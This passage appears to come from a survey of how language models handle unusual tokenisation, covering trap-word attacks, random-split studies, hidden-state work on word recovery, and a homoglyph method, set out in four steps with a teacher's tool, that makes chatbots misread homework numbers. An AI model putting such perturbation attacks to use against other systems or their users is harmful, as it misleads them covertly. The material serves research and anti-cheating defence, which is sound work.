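Every model tested on both Chinese sets did better on the automatically generated items. Wang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's sentences being more regular in style than the ones they wrote themselves.

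### Later tests

All of these models are now old, and a partial search found no test of ADT on the large models of 2026. In the closest later test, *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same design, mix of training text and starting values, so that only the tokeniser differed. Native speakers then altered 40 easy questions in five languages. When the changes were noise, a category that includes typos, look-alikes, scanning errors and missing spaces, the models lost on average 15% of their accuracy in English and 21% in the other languages.

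In one Turkish spacing error, "gün sayısı" (number of days) loses its space, and the Llama 3.2 tokeniser splits it into gü, ns, ay, ısı. "Ay" is Turkish for "month", so the error accidentally creates a trap word. However, the averages combine missing spaces with all the other noise, so they don't show the effect of a missing space alone.

The loss across all types of alteration ranged from 17% with the best tokeniser to 27% with the worst. The best, TokenMonster, has only 32,000 entries, all learned from English, but it looks ahead and revises splits before finalising them. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it did well because it gives the same word the same tokens more consistently than the others. Model size mattered less. Three otherwise identical models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%, with most of the improvement on noise. Chai and colleagues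 reported in 2024 that such problems affect larger models less but still affect them.

### Do the wrong splits cause the errors?

Wang and colleagues conclude that wrong splits stop models from understanding the text and so cause wrong answers. The high error rates make the evidence for this look stronger than it is.

The error rates on the hand-made sets are unreliable partly because the sets are small. GPT-4o's 64.29% is 9 wrong answers out of 14. Even if the 14 items were a random sample of such sentences, that result would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 39% to 84%. The figures are also unstable. Llama-3-70B got 9 English items wrong on the researchers' own machines and 6 on the same questions through an online service. Wang and colleagues take GPT-4o's failure to improve on the older GPT-4 as a sign that progress has not fixed the problem. But the two models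 differ by a single item in English, and GPT-4o did better on the much larger automatic set, with 75 errors against 89.

The items are also far from a random sample. Only 894 of the 8,000 automatic ones (11%) passed the filter, even with three attempts. Some of the others may have been rejected because the tokeniser split them correctly, but the low yield suggests that most such junctions do little harm in a normal sentence. GPT-4o's 32.47% is therefore its error rate on sentences that had already caused another model to fail, and its rate on ordinary Chinese text must be far lower. Even Qwen-7B, whose vocabulary supplied the trap words, answered a fifth of the final items correctly.

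The hand-made sets may have a similar bias. When the researchers ran the eight open models locally, seven got every item from their own vocabulary wrong. This could be because the trap words were carefully chosen, or because someone kept rewriting each sentence until the model failed. The paper doesn't specify which happened.

Wang and colleagues also treated an answer containing the trap word as a sign that the model had split the sentence wrongly. They could check the split directly for an open model. For GPT-4o, this reasoning assumes what the experiment was meant to show, because a model can answer "stable" for other reasons.

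#### A missing space can mislead people too

A tokenisation-level attack, by definition, requires that a person still read the altered text as the original question. Some of the English items may not meet this condition. In one, an automotive shop mainly sells "carbonnets". The intended reading is "car bonnets", but the letters can equally be read as "carbon nets", and only the word "automotive" makes that reading less likely. In another, "We are measuring how fathercat is", many people would see "father" first. A few items are odd even with the spaces in place, such as the one about countries that "import sports from another country". Wang and colleagues decided on the human reading of each item themselves, and they report no test with human readers.

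They also report no results for the same sentences with the spaces put back. Without this control, they don't show that the model can answer the question in its ordinary form, which is the third condition of the definition. A control is harder to design for Chinese, because the test sentence is already in its ordinary form, but adding a comma or a space at the true word boundary would be a reasonable substitute.

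#### Same split, different answers

ADT itself provides the best evidence against a simple link between wrong splits and wrong answers. Qwen-7B and Qwen1.5-72B have the same Chinese vocabulary. Wang and colleagues found that both models had made the same incorrect splits in the automatic items that only the larger model got right. Yet the larger model was wrong on 40.26% of the automatic set and the smaller one on 80.09%. Wang and colleagues accept that tokenisation can't explain this difference.

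The gap is probably exaggerated, because the filter selected items that Qwen-7B in particular had failed. On the unfiltered, hand-made Chinese items, the two models got 40 and 35 out of 44 wrong. But Llama 3 shows the same pattern in English. Its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions share a vocabulary, and they got 13 and 9 of the 14 items wrong. A bad split therefore at most makes an error more likely, and a more capable model can often still answer correctly.

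#### Split words in ordinary text

In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) object that ADT contains artificial errors and only one type of task. They left the text of seven standard tests unaltered and asked whether four open models make more mistakes when the tokeniser breaks up words in the input. For each input, they calculated a penalty that rises when the model gives the pieces of a broken word a low probability in their context. The penalty was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones in 17 of the 28 combinations of test and model. For a plain count of broken words, the difference was significant in 12.

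Pawar and colleagues say that this is only a correlation, and they call bad tokenisation a "weak cause" among many. Tokenisers mostly break up rare words, and a question with rare words may be harder for reasons unrelated to tokens. The researchers also tried several penalties and several ways of adding them up, which raises the odds that the best one looks good by chance.

In one of their examples, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 did not accept that "Ostriches put their heads into the sand to avoid the wind" implies "Ostriches bury their heads in the sand", but it did accept the conclusion with "hide" in place of "bury". The tokeniser splits "bury" into "b" and "ury", but "bury" also means something slightly different from "hide", so it is difficult to tell whether the split or the meaning changed the model's answer.

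### The same text with a different split

A cleaner experiment leaves every character alone and changes only the tokens. Zheng and colleagues did it with three open chat models and 20 benchmarks, which included school science questions, general knowledge, reading and mathematics. In one condition they broke the usual tokens at random into smaller valid ones. In the other they gave the model every character as a separate token. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept:

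| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The losses are surprisingly small, given that none of these models was trained on such splits. The models that performed best with ordinary tokens also lost the least performance. Finer splits generally reduced performance more than coarser ones.

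The averages make the models look a little more robust than they are, because some of the benchmarks are multiple choice and a model can score by guessing. On the harder of two sets of science questions, OLMo-2 fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 42% of its original score, but guessing among the four options would get about 25% of the questions right. Qwen-2.5 lost only 2.6 points on the same questions. Its weak spot was a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, where splitting the text into single characters cut its score from 72.4% to 45.8%, no better than guessing between two nouns.

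All three models held up better when they wrote out a short answer than when they had to name an option immediately. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because models write their answers in normal tokens even when the question has odd ones, so after a few words they can draw on their own normally split text.

The tolerance seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. When a prompt was split into single characters, the raw versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 produced garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear". They could still recognise the words, however. When Zheng and colleagues asked the raw and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat an oddly split word, both succeeded more than 90% of the time. But both versions apparently had trouble telling an odd split from a typing error. Given an oddly split word and a real misspelling, the raw version picked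 out the misspelling 48.2% of the time and the chat version 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

#### Splits that help

The usual split is not always the best one. Llama 3.1 groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. People group from the right, as in 8,492,079,913, so thousands line up with thousands and millions with millions when they add numbers of different lengths. When Zheng and colleagues gave the model digits grouped from the right, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

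Splitting text into single characters also helped with tasks that depend on spelling. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. An ordinary question about large numbers can thus suffer from a bad split that no attacker caused, and an unusual split is not in itself a fault.

### Differences between languages

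Zheng and colleagues tested mainly English, which has a large share of most vocabularies. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment in 27 languages with six benchmarks. Averaged over languages, the models lost these shares of their normal score:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
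| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

In the study by Zheng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 12.3% under random splits, about half as much. The benchmarks were different, so language may not account for the whole difference. The two studies also disagree on a smaller point. Ghosh and Jyothi found that written answers suffered more than multiple choice. This may be because one of their two written tests is mathematics and the other requires the model to copy the exact answer from a passage.

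Performance in English was among the most stable, while performance in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian fell more as the splits became finer. Ghosh and Jyothi connect this with how many tokens a language normally needs per word. Questions whose words are already split seem to tolerate further splitting less well. In English, the model was significantly less likely to withstand a random split when the normal split of that question was already fragmented. The researchers don't claim to have found the cause, since languages with fragmented words also tend to have less training text.

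In some languages, a tokeniser can split a sentence in only a few ways. Qwen3's tokeniser already cuts Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical test sentence has only about a dozen valid splits, compared with roughly 10^60 with Gemma's tokeniser. Many Armenian sentences have exactly one. Random splits therefore lower Qwen3's Gujarati score very little, but that score was already low.

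Larger models did somewhat better. On a reading comprehension test, the loss from random splits fell from 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 10.8% for the 14-billion version.

#### Moved boundaries or longer text?

Random splits nearly always increase the number of tokens, so a loss could come from the extra length instead of the odd boundaries. The zero-width spaces in the Intel study had the same problem. To control for length, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions using only odd splits with a token count within 5% of the normal split's. They report that the losses largely persisted, and conclude that the boundaries themselves matter.

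Their figures support a weaker version of this. With splits up to 5% longer than normal, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic, but only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English and from 86.9% to 86.7% in Chinese. In French it rose slightly. The average loss over the 24 languages was 2.8 points. With no limit on length, even the most robust of the three models lost more than twice as much on the science questions. The comparison is imperfect because a split of nearly normal length also differs from the normal one in fewer places.

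In English, a random split only breaks words into pieces, since no token crosses a space. In Chinese, it can also join the end of one word to the start of the next, as a trap word does. If tokens that join parts of two words were generally harmful, random splits should have hurt Chinese more than English, but they hardly affected either. In a separate test, which used the models' hidden states to match sentences with their translations, Chinese, Japanese and Korean also withstood single-character splits better than most languages. For Chinese, this is likely because most characters have their own meaning, so a model can work with them one at a time. Chinese would then be more exposed to trap words but less dependent on a correct split.

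### Odd splits in the answer

Models are much worse at writing odd splits than at reading them. Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the start of the repetition, cut off between two words but in the middle of a token. In Chinese, Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 15.4% of cases, and in 93.9% when the researchers moved the cut back to the nearest token boundary.

For example, when a prompt ended in "natural language processin", a small Llama model gave the obvious next letter, g, a probability of only 0.002. In its training text, " processing" was always a single token, so the model learned that a word split into " process" and "in" is not going to be "processing". Larger models did no better and often did worse, perhaps because they have learned more thoroughly how their tokeniser splits text. This problem generally doesn't affect people who use a chatbot, because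 the chat format marks where the user's message ends and the model starts a new one.

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, studied another failure in the model's output. They bracketed 5% of the words in news articles, excluding very common ones, and told open models from four families to replace only the bracketed words. In more than 11,000 trials, the models sometimes replaced a word with the same word split into different tokens. For "unbelievable", a model might write "un", "bel" and "ievable" instead of the single token in the article. Ayoobi and colleagues call this a phantom edit. They think the model treats the different token numbers as a different word, and therefore as a valid replacement.

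The phantom edits fall into eight types. Some involve spaces or line breaks, such as a swap between "February" with and without a leading space. Others split a word ("repaid" into "re" and "paid"), an acronym ("HIV" into "H" and "IV") or a plural ("rights" into "right" and "s"), or divide an unusual name differently. In a closer look at Gemma3-4B, 72.2% of the phantom edits replaced a single token with another single token, mostly the same word with or without its leading space.

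Given that last figure, many phantom edits may be ordinary failures to follow the instruction. Many tokenisers have separate entries for a word with a space before it, as in running text, and without one, as directly after an opening bracket. If the model copied the word and dropped the brackets, the word's token could change without any attempt at an edit. This explanation would also fit Zheng and colleagues' finding that models nearly always write in normal tokens. The researchers also sampled with a fair amount of randomness, which could occasionally produce a stray split.

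Ayoobi and colleagues also reran the test after blocking the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. Phantom edits fell to between 0 and 5% of trials, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. The researchers conclude that the models could already do the task and that the tokeniser had prevented them from doing it. But blocking those tokens makes it harder to write the old word at all, so the model has to write something else. Real replacements would therefore rise whether the original failure came from the tokeniser or from inattention to the instruction.

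A phantom edit is an error in what the model writes, and the model may still have read the article correctly. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a bad split can make a model answer a different question.

### What splitting alone can explain

Experiments by Zheng and colleagues and by Ghosh and Jyothi show that the split alone can change a model's answers, since nothing else differed. But the effect was small for a capable model working in English, with Qwen-2.5-7B losing less than 7% of its score when any word in the prompt could be split at random. In ADT, a single trap word supposedly made GPT-4o fail on most of the English items. The models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but something besides unfamiliar tokens probably contributes to the failures in ADT.

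Some of the result comes from how the items were selected, and some from the missing space, because "carbonnets" is ambiguous however it is split. Splitting itself may also have an effect. Random pieces such as "ta" and "ble" rarely spell a rival word, so the model can only treat them as a damaged "table". A word the model has seen many times, such as "stable", may instead lead it to a coherent wrong reading. In Chinese, Ghosh and Jyothi found evidence against a large effect of this kind, but they only tested boundaries that fell at random, not ones chosen to make a rival word.

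With an open model, it would be easy to test whether the wrong split or the missing space causes these errors. A tester could give the model "movestable" twice, once split into "move" and "stable" and once into "moves" and "table", with the same characters and the same number of tokens both times. If the model answers correctly only with the second split, the trap word caused the error. If it fails with both, the missing space is enough to explain the error. A third trial with the space restored would show whether the model can answer the question at all. None of the studies above ran this comparison on the ADT items, so the share of those errors caused by the split is unknown.

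## How a model rebuilds words from broken tokens

Zheng and colleagues found that chat models keep most of their accuracy when every character is a separate token. Studies of hidden states explain much of this tolerance. A model's early layers usually put the pieces of a word back together, so the later layers work with something close to the whole word. When this repair fails, the later layers work with a different word or with fragments.

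### What a corrupted hidden state is

We can call a hidden state corrupted if it differs from the state that the normal tokens would have produced and the difference harms what the model does next. The difference alone isn't enough, because almost any change to a prompt's tokens changes the hidden states a little.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured the difference directly. They gave the open model OLMo-2-7B programming tasks with the normal split and with random ones, and took the hidden state h at the last token of each prompt. The displacement x is a simple subtraction:

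x = h(odd split) − h(normal split)

The average displacement and its spread both shrank considerably during training, but neither reached zero. The average displacement grew in the final layer, but that layer's state differs from the previous one only by a rescaling step, so the growth may have little to do with damage. Typing errors produced a similar pattern.

A displaced state can be useful. When given odd splits over repeated attempts, the chat version of the model solved some programming tasks that it did not solve with the normal split.

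Most other studies use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. *TokDrift* (2025) used it to compare program code before and after small rewrites that change the tokens, and concluded that the middle layers represent meaning best.

### Gathering the pieces at the last token

These models process text from left to right, so all the pieces of a word first become available at its last piece. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) showed in *From Tokens to Words* that the model rebuilds the word there. They split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". Then, at each layer, they compared the hidden state of the last piece with every row of the embedding table to find the closest vocabulary entry.

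In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, the best match was the original word in more than 80% of cases at around layer 15. The rate then fell, possibly because later layers shift to predicting the next word. The match was right in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. For words with a typing error, it was right for only about 40% at the best layer and 66% in at least one layer.

Many words have no token of their own, so the table has no row for them to match. Kaplan and colleagues copied the hidden state of each such word's last token into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. This worked for 64% of the words at the best layers, but 22.6% failed at every layer. The researchers suggest that the model may have no stored representation of those words. The copying method could also be at fault.

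Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found evidence of the same process. Llama-2-7b's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", which have nothing to do with north or east. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the current token and those before it from a single hidden state. The classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word, but not at other tokens. They think the model overwrites the pieces as it forms the word.

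The rebuilt word also affects the answer. Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and asked Llama2-7B for the capitals, and it answered correctly 88% of the time. In about 5% of the layers, the update from the layer's small network matched the country's name. Deleting those updates cut accuracy to 41%, while deleting the same number at random cut it only to 74%.

### Which parts of the model do the work

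Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this rebuilding to particular components of the model. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity, near the end of the network, between the hidden state at the last piece of a split word and the hidden state the same word produces as a single token. Canonicity predicts the model's behaviour well. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

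Busigin and Pinter then paired words that share a piece. Llama2-7B rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or" (canonicity 0.91) but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or" (0.48). Since the last piece is identical, the difference must come through attention, the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. They ran both words, copied the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and let that run finish. Doing this in the model's second layer (Layer 1 in their count, which starts at 0) moved the final state away from "error" and towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this single copy closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a well-rebuilt "poor". A comparable test on ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only about 6%.

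Other pairs share the first piece. "Fo" and "lder" rebuild "folder" well (0.94), while "fo" and "od" rebuild "food" poorly (0.51). Copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, because attention brings nearly the same signal from "fo" in both runs. Copying the output of the small network in the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore passes on a weak signal about the earlier piece, and the small network combines it with the last piece.

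A model needs more layers to rebuild a word split into more pieces. For two pieces, the hidden state after Layer 2 was enough to close 80% of the gap. Six pieces took until Layer 6, and the middle pieces passed the signal along. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested. The number of layers depended on how a model represents the order of its tokens. For two pieces, models with rotary encoding, such as Llama 2, needed one to five layers, while older designs that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2, needed five to ten.

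These layers come well before layer 15, where Kaplan and colleagues' matches peaked, but the two studies measured different things. Kaplan and colleagues counted a word only once its own vocabulary entry was the best match, while Busigin and Pinter looked for the first layer that held enough information for the rest of the network to finish the word.

The two papers disagree about what the small networks do. Kaplan and colleagues believe the networks retrieve the word from a stored inner vocabulary. Busigin and Pinter turned the output of the Layer 1 network up from zero to its normal strength, and canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that the lack of a sudden step rules out retrieval. This doesn't follow, because adding more and more of a retrieved vector would also move the hidden state smoothly towards the word.

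### One word, two splits

Busigin and Pinter gave Llama2-7B the word "shown" on its own, as a single token and split in two different ways. The last column lists the pieces of text that the model predicted were most likely to come next.

| Input | Canonicity | Most likely next pieces |
|---|---|---|
| shown | (reference) | in 21.1%, on 8.8%, below 8.2% |
| sh + own | 0.96 | in 19.6%, on 7.2%, below 7.2% |
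| show + n | 0.29 | ights 4.1%, roll 3.2%, eth 2.7% |

The successful split should go through these steps, if it follows the average pattern:

1. The model fetches the embeddings of "sh" and "own". At the second position there is so far only "own", a common word with an unrelated meaning.
2. In Layer 1, attention adds a small signal from "sh" to that position.
3. The small network in the same layer combines the signal with "own", and the hidden state turns towards "shown".
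4. The next few layers complete the word. By layer 30 the state is almost the same as for the intact word, and the model expects "in", "on" or "below" to follow.

The other split leaves a complete verb, "show", and a single letter, "n". Step 3 fails, and the state at "n" never comes close to "shown". The model's top prediction for the next piece is "ights", which would make "nights", so it apparently treats the "n" as the start of a new word. "Advanced" fails the same way when split into "advance" and "d", and the model continues the "d" with "raft" or "iet".

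A person would probably find "show" and "n" the easier split, since it keeps the verb whole. For the model, the length of the last piece may matter more. Busigin and Pinter give a good and a bad split for six words, and in all six the good split has the longer last piece ("ad" and "vanced", for example). That would make sense if the model rebuilds the word at the last piece, because very few words end in "vanced" and thousands end in "d". But five of the six come from the most extreme cases, and "or" leads to both a success and a failure in the pairs above, so length can't be the whole explanation.

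A simple classifier could already tell successful splits from failed ones using the hidden state after Layer 2. It scored 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It only had to separate the best fifth from the worst fifth, which is easier than judging the cases in between.

All of these words have their own token, because the method needs an intact version for comparison. Rare words, names and technical terms often do not, so it is unknown whether the model assembles them in the same way.

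### Word recovery in whole questions

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked at complete multiple-choice questions in which every character was a separate token. They call the rebuilding of the normal tokens inside the model word recovery, and they calculate a recovery score for each layer ℓ:

R(ℓ) = |T ∩ P(ℓ)| / |T|

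T is the set of distinct tokens the question would normally have. To get P(ℓ), the researchers take each character's hidden state in layer ℓ, find the five vocabulary entries that match it best, pool the results, and calculate the share of T that appears in the pool. If "What is natural gas?" normally has five tokens and four of them are in the pool, P(ℓ) is 4/5, or 80%.

The score slightly overstates recovery because a token counts as recovered even if it turns up at the wrong place in the question, and a question mark counts even though it was never broken. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis, counting only matches at a token's own characters. The scores fell a little, but the pattern across layers and models stayed the same. Random splits into larger pieces gave similar curves.

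#### Removing a word from the hidden states

A high score means that a researcher can read the word from the hidden states, but the model may not use it. To find out, Yang and colleagues deleted the word and checked whether the answers got worse. Every vocabulary entry has an output vector w, which the model uses to decide how likely that token is to come next. At each character of the word, the researchers replaced the hidden state h with

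h − ⟨h, w⟩ w

Here ⟨h, w⟩ is the dot product, which measures how far h points in the direction of w. If w has length 1, the new state is h with its component along w removed. The researchers applied this at every layer from a chosen one to the last.

Accuracy fell substantially when the deletion began in the early layers, where words first become readable, and hardly at all when it began late. In Llama-3.2-3B, deleting from the early layers greatly reduced accuracy even though only about a quarter of the tokens were readable there. Most of the others became readable only in the middle and late layers, by which point deletion had little effect.

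This is good evidence that the model uses the recovered words, but some of the damage from early deletions could come from changing the hidden states at so many layers. A deletion that starts early changes more layers than one that starts late, and the researchers report no comparison in which they deleted an unrelated direction instead.

#### Masking attention within a word

If attention gathers the pieces of a word, blocking attention between them should prevent recovery. Yang and colleagues set the attention score between any two characters of the same word to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero, and left all other attention unchanged. Accuracy dropped sharply when they blocked it from the early layers on, but much less when they blocked it only in later layers. Blocking it in just the first five layers lowered the recovery score for every model and every set of questions.

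In one example, the researchers split "What is the capital of France?" into characters and blocked attention only among the six letters of "France". Before the change, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 99.98%. Afterwards, "Paris" had 18%, "Rome" 17%, "Berlin" 12% and "Madrid" 7%. The rest of the question still called for a city, but the model had lost most of the information about which country was meant. A broken word can evidently lead to a fluent answer to a different question. But the researchers broke the word by altering the model, which someone who can only edit the text can't do.

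### Recovery and robustness

The results on ARC-Easy, the easier of two sets of school science questions, show the limits of the recovery score. The last column gives the score at each model's best layer.

| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, single characters | Points lost | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 3.5 | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 35.8 | 69.9% |
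| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 2.3 | 53.8% |

The share of tokens a model recovers does not predict robustness across model families. Qwen recovers the smallest share and loses the least accuracy, while Llama recovers more than Qwen and loses about 15 times as many points. Gemma recovers nearly all tokens and loses little accuracy. Qwen's lead over Gemma is specific to this test, since Gemma lost less on a set of common-sense questions (5.9 points against 9.1), but Llama lost more than 30 points on each of the four question sets.

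Timing may explain Llama's result. Its score of 69.9% comes from the later layers, and the deletion experiment suggests that words recovered there come too late to help with the answer. Llama is also the smallest of the three models.

Qwen's low score is harder to explain. The model did especially poorly on long tokens, recovering 86% of those with two characters but only 39% of those with five or more. The score may also miss some words that Qwen did rebuild. It compares hidden states with the input embeddings, so it could miss a word that Qwen2.5-7B represents in a form that later layers can use but that doesn't resemble the word's embedding. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge the same weakness in canonicity, which would count a useful but unusual representation as a partial failure.

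Within a model family, the models that recover more words also lose less accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that larger Qwen models recovered more words in the early layers, and that accuracy fell by 24.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 6.7 for the 3-billion model and 2.3 for the 7-billion model. Gemma-2-2B recovered less than Gemma-2-9B and lost 33.7 points. However, early recovery may not be the reason, since larger models are better at most things.

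Mistral-7B's recovery curve looks much like that of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another family, but its accuracy fell 58.4 points to 25.1%, about what guessing among four options would give. The researchers tested two design differences as explanations, and neither accounted for the gap.

### When the letters themselves change

Apart from the typing errors, these experiments kept ordinary letters in the right order and only split them into smaller tokens. A homoglyph replaces a letter with a different character. The closest evidence on how models handle that comes from research on misspelled words.

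In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp". In three Llama models, they compared the hidden state at the last token of the scrambled word with that of the intact word. The two states were unrelated at the input. By the last layer, the models had almost completely repaired words with a quarter of their inner letters scrambled, but words with all their inner letters scrambled reached a similarity of only about 0.5. In the largest model (70 billion parameters), the similarity for badly scrambled words rose and then fell, perhaps because the hidden state had converged on another meaning.

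Replacing the surrounding words with underscores made little difference, so the models relied mainly on the letters. But every test word had at least ten letters. Context may matter more for a short word or a single digit, which gives the model far fewer characters to use.

A misspelling usually also changes the number of tokens, so a study has to separate the effect of the wrong letter from the effect of the unusual split. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, did this with three versions of each text. For example, one had "young" as a single token, another had the typo "youneg", which splits into "you" and "neg", and the third had the correct spelling split into "y" and "oung". They then looked for neurons, the individual units of the small networks, that were more active on the typo than on either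 correct version.

Tsuji and colleagues found neurons that help repair typos. Switching off the top 0.5% of neurons in the smallest Gemma 2 model cut its accuracy on texts with a typo from 86% to 73%, and on clean texts from 100% to 84%. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that the typo-repairing neurons also handle general features of grammar and word structure.

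A partial search found no study of a model's hidden states when its input contains homoglyphs. Alexander and colleagues saw only the chatbots' answers, so their homework study can't show what happens inside the model. Any claim that word recovery repairs words containing homoglyphs is so far an inference from experiments on finely split words and misspellings.

It is reasonable to infer that a model can rebuild a word such as "table" with a Cyrillic а. The other letters are still there and in order, so attention and the small networks can presumably combine them as they do after a typo. The drop from 80% to 40% in the work of Kaplan and colleagues suggests that this probably works less often than with ordinary letters. The figure for look-alikes could be higher or lower than 40%, because the model may have often seen the foreign character in place of the Latin letter, or may associate it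 only with Russian. Zero-width spaces leave all the letters intact but put extra tokens between them, which is more like splitting the word into small pieces.

The 6 in the jug puzzle is different because a one-digit number has no other characters to rebuild it from. If the model has not learned what the look-alike stands for, it can only infer the number from the rest of the question.

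## Homework questions that models answer from memory

Alexander and colleagues tried to make chatbots infer the wrong number when they can't identify a digit. Their questions come from discrete mathematics (logic, proofs, number theory and counting), which computer science students usually take early on. Two of the researchers had already tried altering programming assignments in Salim, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Impeding LLM-assisted Cheating in Introductory Programming Assignments via Adversarial Perturbation*. Theory questions are usually shorter, which leaves fewer characters to alter. The new study's questions average 173 characters, and the shortest has 32.

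### A question that survives heavy damage

One question is whether a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is always irrational. A rational number, such as 3/4, can be written as a fraction of two whole numbers, and an irrational number, such as √2, cannot. The product is always irrational. If a nonzero rational r times an irrational x gave a rational p, then x would equal p/r. Dividing one rational number by another gives a rational number, so x would be rational, which contradicts the assumption that it is irrational.

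The researchers replaced more and more characters in this question with look-alikes, until they had changed nearly all of them. They admit that people would find the last version difficult to read, but ChatGPT and Gemini still answered it correctly.

They then went back to ordinary characters and deleted the word "rational", so the question was about any nonzero number. The new statement is false, because √2 times √2 is 2. In a typical answer, the model called the statement true, put "rational" back without comment and proved the textbook version.

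In the first experiment, the models may have decoded the look-alikes, since every character was still there in some form. Models can read badly damaged text. In one test from *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), a stray character followed every letter. A reasoning model solved 57.5% of those problems, and 72.8% when told to write out the clean text first. In the second experiment, the word was gone, so the model must have supplied it from what it had learned.

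Alexander and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models may have memorised famous questions, or they may have a general way of filling in missing information that favours whatever was in their training data. The method works the same way in either case.

### Using the repair against the model

The method has four steps:

1. Find a part of the question that the model expects so strongly that it will put it back if it is missing.
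2. Change the question at that point, so that what the model expects is now wrong. If the question already has numbers, this can be as simple as turning an 8-gallon jug into a 6-gallon one. If not, the teacher first rewrites it to make room for one. In the question about irrational numbers, the researchers named the two numbers x and y, then changed x to 7x.
3. Find a look-alike of the new character that people can read but the model can't identify. The researchers tested candidates by asking chatbots "What is 7?" with a look-alike in place of the 7. They also had to reject candidates that didn't look enough like a 7.
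4. Put the look-alike into the changed question.

It is essential to change the number as well as disguise it. If a teacher replaces the 8 in the jug puzzle with a character that looks like 8, the model can guess 8 and be right. If the character looks like 6 instead, that guess is wrong. The new question should still test the same skill, so that a student who can solve the original can solve it too.

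The researchers also built a small tool for teachers that generates the test question for step 3 and replaces selected characters in the homework text.

### What the chatbots got wrong

#### Skipped characters

One exercise asks for a grammar, a set of rewriting rules, that generates every string of n zeros followed by 2n ones. The researchers replaced the 2 with a look-alike of 7. A person now sees 0ⁿ1⁷ⁿ and needs seven ones for every zero. Two rules are enough:

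- S → 0S1111111
- S → (nothing)

Each use of the first rule adds one 0 on the left and seven 1s on the right, and the second rule ends the string. ChatGPT's first rule was S → 0S1, which adds only one 1 for each 0, so its grammar generates 0ⁿ1ⁿ. For n = 1, the displayed question requires 01111111, but ChatGPT's grammar generates 01.

Replacing a 1 in the same exercise did not work. The zeros and ones there are only labels, which a model can copy into its rules without identifying them, but it must identify the number that determines how many copies to make.

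ChatGPT also skipped the doctored 7 in the question about 7x and y, and proved that xy is irrational. Its answer, "true", is still correct, because 7x is a nonzero rational number whenever x is. A lenient marker might take off only one point, since the proof needs just one more line to say that if 7xy were rational, dividing it by 7 would make xy rational too. A look-alike of 0 would have been a better choice, because the product would then be 0, which is rational, and a model that skipped the 0 would wrongly answer "true".

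#### A replaced number

In the jug puzzle, Gemini replaced the 6 with the textbook's 8. The table follows the textbook solution pour by pour, listing the gallons in the big, 5-gallon and 3-gallon jugs, in that order.

| Pour | Starting with 8 gallons | Starting with 6 gallons |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 |
| 1. Big jug into 5-gallon jug | 3, 5, 0 | 1, 5, 0 |
| 2. 5-gallon jug into 3-gallon jug | 3, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
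| 3. 3-gallon jug into big jug | 6, 2, 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| 4. 5-gallon jug into 3-gallon jug | 6, 0, 2 | 4, 0, 2 |
| 5. Big jug into 5-gallon jug | 1, 5, 2 | 0, 4, 2 |
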